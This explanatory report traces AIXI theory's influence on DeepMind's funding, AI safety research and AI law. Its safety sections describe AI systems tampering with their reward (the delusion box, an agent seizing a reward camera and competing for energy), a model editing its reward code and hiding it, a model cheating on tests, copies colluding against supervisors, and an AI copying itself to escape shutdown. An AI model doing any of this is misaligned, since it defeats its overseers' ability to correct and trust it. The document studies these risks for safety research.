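### DeepMind's first investors

In 2008 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his academic work. The institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded, studied the risks of machines more intelligent than people and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The prize is one of the few payments made directly for work on universal AI. It also shows that Legg already had a reputation among the people who would help DeepMind raise money.

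Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was DeepMind's first major investor. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), he contributed £1.4 million of an initial £2 million. Thiel was already a leading donor to the Singularity Institute and had helped start its annual Singularity Summit. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco and met Thiel at an associated party. Hassabis knew that Thiel had been a strong chess player, so he talked about chess instead of pitching the company, and this got them a proper meeting.

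Legg's talk at the summit was about measuring machine intelligence, so Thiel may well have heard of the universal intelligence measure. But there is no record that the theory persuaded him to invest. He had been funding work on advanced AI for years, and his investment in DeepMind is usually attributed to the founders and their ambition to build AGI. Legg's background in universal AI helped DeepMind reach Thiel mainly by bringing Legg into the same circle.

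Other early backers of DeepMind had their own reasons for investing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had become worried about the dangers of AI after reading Yudkowsky. Elon Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. Both motives come from the wider argument about AGI, which people could accept without knowing about AIXI.

### Grants for safety theory

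MIRI received much more money than Legg did, and some of its research starts from AIXI. Its papers from the mid-2010s use Solomonoff induction and the universal intelligence measure as a starting point, then ask what changes when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made four main grants to MIRI:

- $500,000 in 2016
- $3.75 million in 2017
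- $2.1 million in 2019
- $7.7 million in 2020

These grants add up to about $14 million, but they supported the whole organisation, including work unrelated to AIXI. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research in 2016. When it increased its support the following year, it cited a very positive outside review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. That work is about reasoning under uncertainty and does not depend on AIXI's rule for choosing actions. The $14 million is therefore an upper limit on what these grants contributed to research on AIXI, and the true figure is probably far lower.

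The link is much clearer for a 2018 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The institute awarded Hutter $276,000 specifically for safety research on the theory, in a project called "The Control Problem for Universal AI".

Public money funded research on the theory itself. The Swiss National Science Foundation helped fund Hutter's early work on AIXI at IDSIA and his 2007 article with Legg, and the Australian Research Council later supported his group in Canberra. The papers' acknowledgements give grant numbers but no amounts. Such grants show that expert reviewers considered the research worth supporting, but this is an effect within academia.

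### The theory's share of AI spending

The comparison below uses Stanford University's estimate of worldwide corporate investment in AI, which includes mergers and acquisitions.

| Money | Period | Amount | Connection to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter Prize awards | 2006–2024 | €37,895 | The theory's inventor set up the prize |
| Singularity Institute prize to Legg | 2008 | $10,000 | Rewarded a researcher in universal AI |
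| Future of Life Institute grant to Hutter | 2018 | $276,000 | Paid for safety research on universal AI |
| Open Philanthropy's main grants to MIRI | 2016–2020 | About $14 million | Covered some work that starts from AIXI |
| Corporate investment in AI worldwide | 2024 | $252.3 billion | None documented |

The first three rows total roughly $330,000, about what companies invested in AI every 40 seconds in 2024. Including all of MIRI's grants and a hypothetical $10 million for the public research grants would raise the total to about $24 million, or 0.01 per cent of that year's investment.

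DeepMind could change this result, but the available evidence gives no basis for crediting AIXI with any percentage of the company's price. It connects the investors' decisions to the founders and to AGI in general. Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind in 2014, so even a 1 per cent share would be £4 million, many times the first three rows combined.

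## Has the theory shaped thinking about AI safety?

When researchers began to study the dangers of AI far more capable than people, they had no such system to experiment on. They could study AIXI instead, because its equation determines what the agent does in any situation. A researcher can invent a situation, work out AIXI's choice and let others check the reasoning. But a correct conclusion about AIXI may be false of the systems companies actually build.

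### An agent that controls its own reward

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. The rats pressed it repeatedly, sometimes instead of eating. The equivalent in a machine is called reward tampering, or wireheading. *Delusion Box*, a wiki article on the online forum LessWrong, credits Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on that channel to train it.

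Mark Ring of IDSIA and Laurent Orseau, who later joined DeepMind, made the argument precise in 2011. Their paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a hypothetical "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a small program. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent perceives only the result.

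An AIXI-like agent can program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does so once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is a box. Using the box is worth at least $p$, even if the attempt brings nothing when there is no box. Honest work is worth at most $p\,\bar r + (1-p)$, even if it brings the full reward when there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

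$$p > p\,\bar r + (1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is two thirds if honest work brings a reward of 0.5, and about 91 per cent if it brings 0.9. An agent can still reach the higher threshold by exploring. AIXI makes no mistake here by its own standard, because its equation doesn't refer to what the reward was for.

Ring and Orseau gave the same box to three other ideal agents, which differ from AIXI only in what they maximize.

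| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (AIXI) | Reward | Shows itself the maximum reward, but can still observe the rest of the world |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

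The goal-seeking agent is the most easily drawn to the box. Its goal loses half its value with each step of delay, so if success takes ten steps in the world and three in the box, a 1 per cent probability that the box exists is enough for it to choose the box. The knowledge-seeking agent resists because the output of a program it wrote teaches it little about the world. Ring and Orseau concluded that this agent might be the best basis for AGI. But an agent that seeks only knowledge has no more reason than AIXI to do what people want.

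Ring and Orseau also made the agent's code part of the world, where other things could change it. An agent that stimulates itself and already receives the maximum reward can lose only if something alters its code. Under their conditions, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose sole aim is to survive, so such a machine may not be as harmless as it seems. They argued this for a simplified case and presented their results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems.

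### Learning what to value

At the same 2011 conference, Daniel Dewey proposed giving up reward altogether. In his view, a reward-maximizer's goal is always the reward, which is not a human goal, so such a machine will often work at cross-purposes to people. Dewey's alternative, the value learner, does not know at first what it should value. Its designers give it a set of candidate utility functions, each of which scores whole histories, and a rule for what counts as evidence about which one is right. It chooses its action by

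$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a_k) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

Here $h$ is a possible complete history of actions and observations, and $h_{<k}$ is the part that has already happened. The first probability is the chance that the action leads to that history. The second is the chance that $U$ is the right utility function, given everything the history would reveal.

The LessWrong post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance, by the drone's estimate, that the owner wants the sandwich at work, and a correct delivery is worth 1. Flying straight to the workplace has an expected value of 0.6. If checking the owner's calendar would reveal the right place but subtract 0.1 from the value, checking first has an expected value of 0.9, so the drone does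 that.

The same formula can reward interference with the evidence. If a wanted delivery were worth 1 at the owner's workplace but only 0.5 at a distant home, the drone would do better when the calendar showed "work". A drone that takes the calendar at face value and can edit it therefore has a reason to change the entry to "work". Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) works out when agents have such a motive and describes an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. Soares's MIRI paper *The Value Learning Problem* treats value learning as a set of open problems, including how a machine could learn values from labelled examples.

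Bill Hibbard's solution was to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its inputs. Faking its inputs would then not raise the agent's utility, because according to its model the world would not have improved. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard grants that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to use it.

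### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Ring and Orseau's thought experiment assumes that the agent already has access to a "delusion box", which lets it alter its own observations. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for a way to tamper with its reward, because it cannot determine from its observations what the reward represents.

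Cohen and Hutter illustrated this in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for the news site The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Everything that has happened so far fits two hypotheses, that the reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will then match the paper, because it always arrives through the camera.

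The test is worthwhile only if the agent plans far enough ahead. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per cycle honestly, gives the camera hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, and could earn 1 per cycle by controlling the camera. By testing, it loses at most one cycle's reward, 0.8. An agent that plans over 1,000 cycles expects to gain about $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 1000 = 20$, so it tests, but one that plans over ten cycles expects to gain only about 0.2, so it does not.

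After the test, the agent tries to make the camera see a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who want to interfere. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would therefore compete with humanity for all usable energy, and that people would lose.

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* states the argument's six assumptions and discusses how each might fail.

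| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It earns reward well without ever asking where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its designers make it pessimistic or keep it close to imitating people |
| It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that reward is the physical signal | It has only ever encountered a small artificial world, such as a chessboard |
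| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | It plans only a short way ahead, or it has stopped learning |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably do whatever theory does not rule out | Its designers seal it in a room with its operator |
| It can beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | Nobody ever builds an agent that advanced |

Using deliberately optimistic estimates, Cohen put the chance of human survival at no more than 61 per cent if people develop AGI. Of that, 48 points came from the chance that governments or other groups would prevent dangerous agents. Only ten points came from the chance that at least one assumption would fail for every such agent built by people not trying to avoid the problem. These numbers are Cohen's personal judgements and do not follow from the formal argument.

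The argument extends beyond numerical rewards. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar failure in approximate solutions to assistance games, in which a machine infers people's preferences from their behavior. They also review possible remedies, including short planning horizons, imitation of people and quantilization, which picks at random from the better actions that a trusted policy might take.

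The main objection concerns the first assumption. Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" argues that training with rewards strengthens whatever computations came before the reward, and need not produce an agent that wants reward. On this view, a robot trained to collect litter might come to value collecting litter rather than reward.

In the essay, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each 50 times. To do well, it must use its early scores to work out what produces reward and then pursue it. Critics answered that people do this too, using prior ideas of what success in a game looks like, without coming to value reward itself. Cohen considers pursuing success and pursuing reward equivalent whenever reward is the measure of success. An agent that has learned this strategy for new games would also find it useful elsewhere.

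But an agent can know how to get reward without wanting it. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about. Cohen answers that an agent's deeper motive doesn't matter if it behaves as a reward-maximizer. That answer applies only to agents that behave that way in every relevant situation, and the monk does not. Critics also accept part of the conclusion, since an agent with other goals might seize control of its reward to stop further training from changing those goals.

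The two sides also disagree about the evidence from humans. Cohen thinks people do not live for dopamine, because evolution gave them many innate desires, and accuses the critics of treating the brain as a pure reinforcement learner. The critics reply that their theory includes innate reward circuits and learning by prediction.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI can't consider a world that contains itself, which matters for safety because real machines can break. It can learn from experience that fire lowers its reward, because it is still running when the low reward arrives, but not that a falling anvil would destroy its processor. In its standard form, it plans as if it will keep choosing actions until the last cycle.

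Researchers gradually made the agent part of its environment. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the agent rewrite its own code and let the environment read it. Such an agent can "die" by changing itself so that it no longer pursues its goal. In follow-up work, they also let the environment alter the agent's memory, and in some of these environments only an agent that acts partly at random can be optimal.

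MIRI drew on this research early. In a note, its paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Dewey, as well as Ring and Orseau, on the danger that a reward-maximizer will hijack its reward. The note adds that such an agent may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. For these reasons, the paper sets reward-maximizers aside and considers machines whose goals concern the state of the world.

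*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, uses AIXI as the standard picture of an agent and asks what happens when that picture fails. An embedded agent is smaller than the world it reasons about, consists of the same stuff, and has no fixed boundary through which all information passes. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting problems into four groups:

- how an agent should compare actions when it is part of the world it is predicting
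- how it can model a world larger than itself
- how it can build or become a more capable successor that keeps its goals
- how it can prevent its own parts from working against it

In one example from the first group, an agent chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own code and tries to prove what each choice would bring. It may prove that taking the ten would bring nothing, and therefore take the five. The proof contains no error. In logic, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent does not take the ten. AIXI avoids this problem only because it treats its actions as inputs from outside the world.

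AIXI is a documented motivation for this part of MIRI's agenda, mostly as a precise example of what was missing. MIRI might have reached many of the same problems without it, because ordinary reinforcement learning also separates the agent from its environment, and philosophers have long studied choices that correlate with others' predictions. MIRI has since shifted much of its effort from technical research to policy and public communication.

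That research also produced the reflective oracle, which was later used in universal AI. Benya Fallenstein and colleagues devised this imaginary device, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. This could create a paradox, since a program could use the oracle to predict its own action and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids the paradox by giving random answers in borderline cases. With it, AIXI-like agents can include one another among their hypotheses.

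*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this device in the most ambitious answer so far to the embedding problem. The team is mostly from Google and includes Hutter. Their agent considers whole universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings, and gives simpler universes more weight. It predicts its own actions along with everything else, so its actions become evidence about the universe it is in.

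That changes how the agent treats others like itself. Suppose two copies of an agent each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its partner's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the partner does. An embedded agent that expects its partner to match its choice with probability $m$ values cooperation at $3m$ and defection at $m + 5(1-m)$, so it cooperates when $m$ exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Universes with similar agents take fewer bits to describe, so the agent's prior gives them more weight.

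Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents learn to predict one another consistently, even though each is predicting the others' predictions. But the ideal version of these agents remains incomputable, and the researchers set out to explain cooperation between learning agents rather than to keep them safe. The same reasoning could help copies of a model cooperate against the people supervising them.

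### Death, ignorance and other goals

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) start from Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that AIXI would arguably seek power whatever rewards its creators chose. They therefore let the agent maximize any suitably well-behaved utility function of its history. This exposes a technical problem that using rewards had hidden. Some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output, and no algorithm can remove them all, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1.

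Earlier work interpreted the missing probability as a chance of death. For example, suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 per cycle, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. If the first cycle's reward is weighted by 1/2 and each later weight is half the previous one, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. However, an agent whose rewards are all negative would choose to die, because death counts as a reward of zero.

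Wyeth and Hutter see no strong reason to equate missing predictions with death, and suggest treating them as total ignorance. The agent then assumes the worst outcome that the missing probability allows. Suppose that, for some action, 80 per cent of the probability predicts futures with an average utility of 0.9, and that the worst possible future has a utility of 0.4. If the other 20 per cent means death with a utility of zero, the action is worth $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. If it means ignorance, the action is worth $0.72 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$. The two interpretations give the same value if the worst possible utility is zero, as it is for AIXI's usual sum of non-negative rewards.

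This gives designers a wider choice of goals, which Wyeth and Hutter consider potentially important for safety. Designers still have to work out which goal to choose and how to get it into a trained network.

### From proofs to laboratory tests

The theory's most direct link to experiments was through DeepMind. In 2017 Leike and seven colleagues published "AI Safety Gridworlds", a set of small computer games that test for particular kinds of unsafe behaviour. Four of the eight had worked on universal AI: Leike, Legg and Everitt, who were current or former doctoral students of Hutter, and Orseau, who had co-invented the delusion box.

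Each game gives the agent a visible reward and keeps a hidden score that measures what the designers really wanted. In one game, the agent earns reward for every tomato that appears watered. It can water the tomatoes or step onto a square with a bucket, which makes them all look watered. The bucket is in effect a delusion box that a working program can use. Another game offers whisky, which brings a reward but makes the agent's later actions mostly random. This tests how an agent deals with changes to itself. Leike and colleagues tried two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, and neither solved the games satisfactorily.

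The games turned arguments about ideal agents into tests that any laboratory could run. But they also cover problems that do not depend on AIXI, such as side effects and unfamiliar conditions. Small grid-based games were also already common in reinforcement learning.

The theory's influence on Everitt's work on incentives is better documented. In a 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter classified the ways in which an ideal Bayesian agent can become misaligned, and thanked Orseau, Leike and Cohen for discussions or comments. A 2019 paper replaced the report and recast the tampering problems as causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows connect the agent's decision to everything it affects. If a path runs from the decision through the reward function to the reward, the agent may gain by changing the function.

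In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter explain one way to remove the gain from tampering. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each diamond it collects and nothing for rocks, but can flip a switch that makes rocks worth 10. An ordinary reward-maximizer flips the switch and collects rocks. A "current-RF" agent judges every plan by the reward function it has now, under which rocks are worthless, so it does not flip the switch.

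Cohen argued in the 2022 essay that under this solution the agent could still tamper with the observations that go into the reward function, and that the proposed remedy for tampering works only if the designers supply a complete model of the environment. Cohen made similar arguments against most of the safety proposals from DeepMind and OpenAI, including the reward-modelling programme that Leike and Legg helped write. The exceptions were short-sighted agents and agents trained to stay close to human behaviour. Developers often use the second method for practical reasons, so some systems may avoid the problem by accident.

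The theory is documented as a motivation for the diagrams. It supplied the problem, while the diagrams came from older research on causes and decisions. Their reach has been modest. The Australian National University's portal lists 50 Scopus citations for Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, less than half the number for the MC-AIXI-CTW paper. There is no documented case of a company changing a deployed model because of the diagrams.

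The theory still supplies concepts to at least some researchers who run experiments on language models. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines when a model that controls its own assessment will inflate the result instead of improving its work. The paper takes its definition of this problem from Orseau and Ring and from Everitt and Hutter.

Other studies began with failures that engineers had seen. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and watched it circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. Engineers can notice such behaviour and want to stop it without knowing about AIXI. Ring and Orseau's argument is also about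 a different problem, in which an agent seizes control of its reward signal rather than exploiting a badly chosen score.

Cohen also co-wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) with Bengio and colleagues. It warns against AI that plans and pursues goals across almost every human task, and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In the theory's terms, this keeps AIXI's prediction and drops its planning. The resemblance alone doesn't show that AIXI inspired the proposal, because many people have suggested limiting AI to answering questions.

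### Did AIXI mislead safety researchers?

Critics argue that AIXI drew attention to the wrong kind of machine. AIXI observes its reward and plans to get more of it. Training uses rewards to adjust a language model's parameters, but the model usually doesn't observe those rewards as numbers, so a proof that AIXI would seize control of its reward signal does not apply to language models. Much of that training also relies on human or AI judgements of the model's answers, which are less likely than a short formula to reward following a goal literally but not as intended. On this view, people who learned about AI from AIXI worried about reward-maximizers when they should have been studying how training changes neural networks.

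In 2011, Legg was asked whether researchers should make AI provably safe before building AGI. He said that some theoretical issues were worth addressing, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of how AGI would work.

Defenders compare the work to early computer security. In 1973 Butler Lampson described how a program might leak confidential data to outsiders, which gave researchers a general problem to work on. An exact model can likewise reveal a danger before anyone has built a system that poses it. Some of the record also counts against the charge of fixation. MIRI's paper set reward-maximizers aside within about a year of Ring and Orseau's results, and Demski and Garrabrant used AIXI mainly to show what it left out.

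AI systems have meanwhile come to partly resemble the agents the theory describes. Wyeth and Hutter note that leading systems learn mainly by predicting the next token, but that reinforcement learning still plays an important role. Meulemans and colleagues credit combining the two with large gains in mathematics and programming. The more a model learns by acting and receiving rewards over long tasks, the more it might benefit from working out how its grader operates.

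An Anthropic experiment from 2024 gives some support to both sides. Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery and ending with falsified checklists. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although nobody had trained it to do so, and in seven of those it also took steps to hide the change. A model without this training never altered its reward in 100,000 trials. Learning to game simple tasks can lead to reward tampering, as the theorists feared, but this model left its reward alone in more than 99.8 per cent of trials, whereas AIXI would tamper whenever it expected to gain reward by doing so.

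## Has the theory reached law and public policy?

A law on AI has to define what it covers. The most widely used official definition of an AI system, like Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, refers to goals and environments. It comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, which revised the wording in 2023. It describes a machine-based system that works "for explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments".

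Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the European Union was expected to use the new wording in its AI Act. Article 3 of the Act, adopted in 2024, follows that wording almost exactly. The resemblance to Legg and Hutter in both texts therefore comes from a single source, the OECD's drafting.

### Where the shared words came from

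The definitions use similar words for different purposes.

| | Legg and Hutter | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it defines | Intelligence, as a matter of degree | An AI system, as a category | An AI system, as a category |
| Goals | The agent must achieve them | The system has explicit or implicit objectives | Same as the OECD |
| Environments | A wide range in which the agent must succeed | Surroundings that the outputs can influence | Same as the OECD |
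| Breadth of ability | Essential | Not required | Not required |
| Autonomy and adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Vary between systems | Autonomy varies, and the system may adapt after deployment |

A spam filter that has learned from examples meets the legal definitions of AI, although it can do only one thing. Legg and Hutter's scale scores every agent, even one that acts at random, so it has no natural boundary between AI and other software. A statute needs one so that companies know whether the law applies to them.

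An OECD expert group prepared the first version of the definition, which member countries adopted in 2019. According to the OECD's book "Artificial Intelligence in Society", published that year, the group based its description on the view of AI in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In that textbook, first published in 1995, an agent perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and a rational agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its objective best. AIXI inherited the same concept of an agent, so the theory and the legal definitions share an origin.

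The OECD's 2023 changes to its definition of AI addressed practical problems of wording. The 2019 version had referred to "human-defined" objectives, which doesn't fit language models well because their aims come partly from their training data. The OECD also worried that the phrase "operate with varying levels" of autonomy might suggest that a single system's autonomy changes over time, though the EU kept a version of that phrase anyway. None of these changes required a theory of ideal agents, and the link between the definitions and universal AI is rated "resemblance only".

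### A list of definitions in Brussels

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, came closer to Legg and Hutter's work with *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues, 2020). The report reviewed 55 documents: 29 from governments and other institutions, 23 from research and three from market analysts. Its contents page lists the research documents by author, and neither Legg nor Hutter appears there or in the references.

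However, nine of the definitions also appear in Legg and Hutter's 2007 survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. They include definitions by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", the engineer James Albus and the computer scientist Pei Wang. Several references match almost character for character. Both documents give the title of a 1976 article by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as "Computer science as empirical enquiry", although the journal printed "inquiry". This shared error suggests that the later list is partly based on the earlier one, directly or through an intermediate copy. The centre's team also used other sources, since it quotes Newell and Simon at greater length than the survey does.

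If the team did use the original collection, it will have seen Legg and Hutter's own definition, which is eighth among those by AI researchers, and left it out. José Hernández-Orallo, who invented the C-Test and knew the universal intelligence measure well, was also on the panel of experts that commented on the report. Samoili and colleagues don't explain the omission, but they complain that most definitions "propose an ideal target rather than a measurable research concept". The same complaint could be made about the universal intelligence measure, because it is incomputable.

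Their analysis is further evidence of a common cause. They found that definitions of AI repeatedly mention perceiving an environment, processing information, making decisions and achieving goals. They trace the language of goals and environments through Albus in 1991 and David Fogel in 1995 back to Newell and Simon in 1976. Legg and Hutter distilled their own definition from a collection that includes all three. A European official who had never heard of universal AI could have found every element of the one-sentence definition in older work.

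The Joint Research Centre's list of AI definitions had little opportunity to shape the law. The Commission had already proposed the AI Act when the centre's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0* came out in October 2021, and the new edition added the Act's definition to the list. This is the only documented case of wording passing between the two. The centre based its own definition on one that the Commission's expert group on AI had published in 2019, and it links that group's idea of rationality to Russell and Norvig. To track AI research and companies, the centre turned its definition into a classification of fields and a set of search terms.

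### Computing thresholds and capability tests

Regulators also need a way to decide which AI models are powerful enough for stricter rules. Most have started with the amount of computation used to train a model.

| Rule | Computing threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 | More than $10^{25}$ operations | A presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings duties to test it and reduce its risks |
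| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Reports to the federal government |
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Transparency duties, the heaviest of them for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

Developers can estimate this number before training begins. For a typical language model, it is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the EU threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model needs about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the threshold. An inspector could check the estimate against records of the hardware used and how long it ran.

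Nobody could check a universal intelligence score in this way. A legislature would first have to choose a reference machine, and companies would have an incentive to lobby for one that gave their models low scores. Even then, regulators could only estimate the score, and the estimate could change while the model stayed the same. If somebody found a program for an environment, and that program was ten bits shorter than the best one known, the environment would count 1,024 times as much. No general method can rule out a still shorter program.

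A legislature could avoid some of these problems by adopting a computable approximation, such as AIQ with one fixed programming language. But the weights would still be wrong for the purpose, because they favor simple tasks and regulators are mainly concerned with a few complicated and dangerous ones. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. A company's computer network surely takes more bits than that, so an agent could learn to break into it without visibly changing its score.

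Computing thresholds are also crude, because they miss small models with dangerous abilities and catch large models without them. *Position* (2025) criticises existing rules for treating computing scale as a proxy for harm and proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take on their own. The laws already allow for some assessment beyond computing scale. The EU Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its benchmark performance and number of users. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

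The tests concern specific abilities. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. This measure bears on a danger that officials recognise, unlike an average over all computable environments.

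### Evidence to the House of Commons

The strongest candidate for influence on policy is a warning from AIXI research that a sufficiently advanced agent would seize control of its own reward. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, published this argument in 2022. Cohen had worked with Hutter on safety results for AIXI-like agents as a doctoral student at Oxford. On 25 January 2023, Cohen and Osborne were the first witnesses in a parliamentary inquiry into the governance of AI.

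According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Cohen told MPs that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". He illustrated the reasoning with animals trained with treats. A dog learns to do what its trainer wants, but can help itself if it finds the treat cupboard. A bear would probably take the treats by force. He then gave the 2022 paper's conclusion that an AI system in control of its own reward would leave people no energy.

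Cohen's proposed remedy also followed the structure of the theory. He separated AI that predicts from AI that plans, the two halves of AIXI, and said the danger did not apply to systems that only predict or that imitate people. He recommended that regulators write rules for "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world" rather than for "AI", because nobody agrees on what "AI" covers. His phrase describes AIXI well, but it also describes a large part of ordinary reinforcement learning. The rules would apply to the design of algorithms, since he doubted that inspectors could work out what happens inside a trained model.

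Some MPs were unconvinced. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people could not just pull the plug. Cohen described a system that first copies itself to another machine, and Metcalfe called that scenario unrealistic. Aaron Bell compared the warning to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen replied that academics had looked closely at that fear and dismissed it, whereas a closer look at planning algorithms had confirmed the concern. He gave a small chance that something like what he warned of would happen within five years, and said it might take more than 60.

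Nobody mentioned AIXI, Hutter or Legg during the 54 questions to the two witnesses. The most natural opportunity came at the start, when the chair, Greg Clark, asked Osborne to define AI and explain why there was no agreed definition. Osborne had recently published with the co-inventor of a formal definition of intelligence, but he endorsed the British government's approach, which focuses on adaptiveness and autonomy. He said that intelligence is hard to define even in people and animals, and he did not expect a unifying definition to emerge. Cohen came a little closer to the universal intelligence measure when he described superhuman AI as better than people across a broad range of tasks, but he used human performance as the standard.

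The hearing's effect is hard to separate from the events that followed. Computer Weekly led its report with Osborne's warning that competition was making technology companies careless about safety. The committee's interim report, UK Parliament's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), came out in August and lists twelve challenges, the last of which is "The Existential challenge". Cohen and Osborne may have helped to put it there. But by then hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so the committee would have had good reason to discuss the subject without hearing from either witness. At most, this was conceptual use of the theory, meaning that it changed how people thought about the problem.

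### A ban on agents that nobody can test

In April 2024, Cohen published a more detailed proposal in *Science* with co-authors including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Russell, whose textbook was the source of the OECD's description of an agent. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024) proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. According to a summary by the database company EBSCO, the article also called for mandatory reporting, so that officials would learn of such work before it produced a dangerous agent.

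The case for a ban depends on the difficulty of testing whether a system would escape human control. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a statement from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that Cohen had joined, argues that testers can only find out by giving the system an opportunity to escape. The test is dangerous if the opportunity is real, and a capable agent may notice if it is fake.

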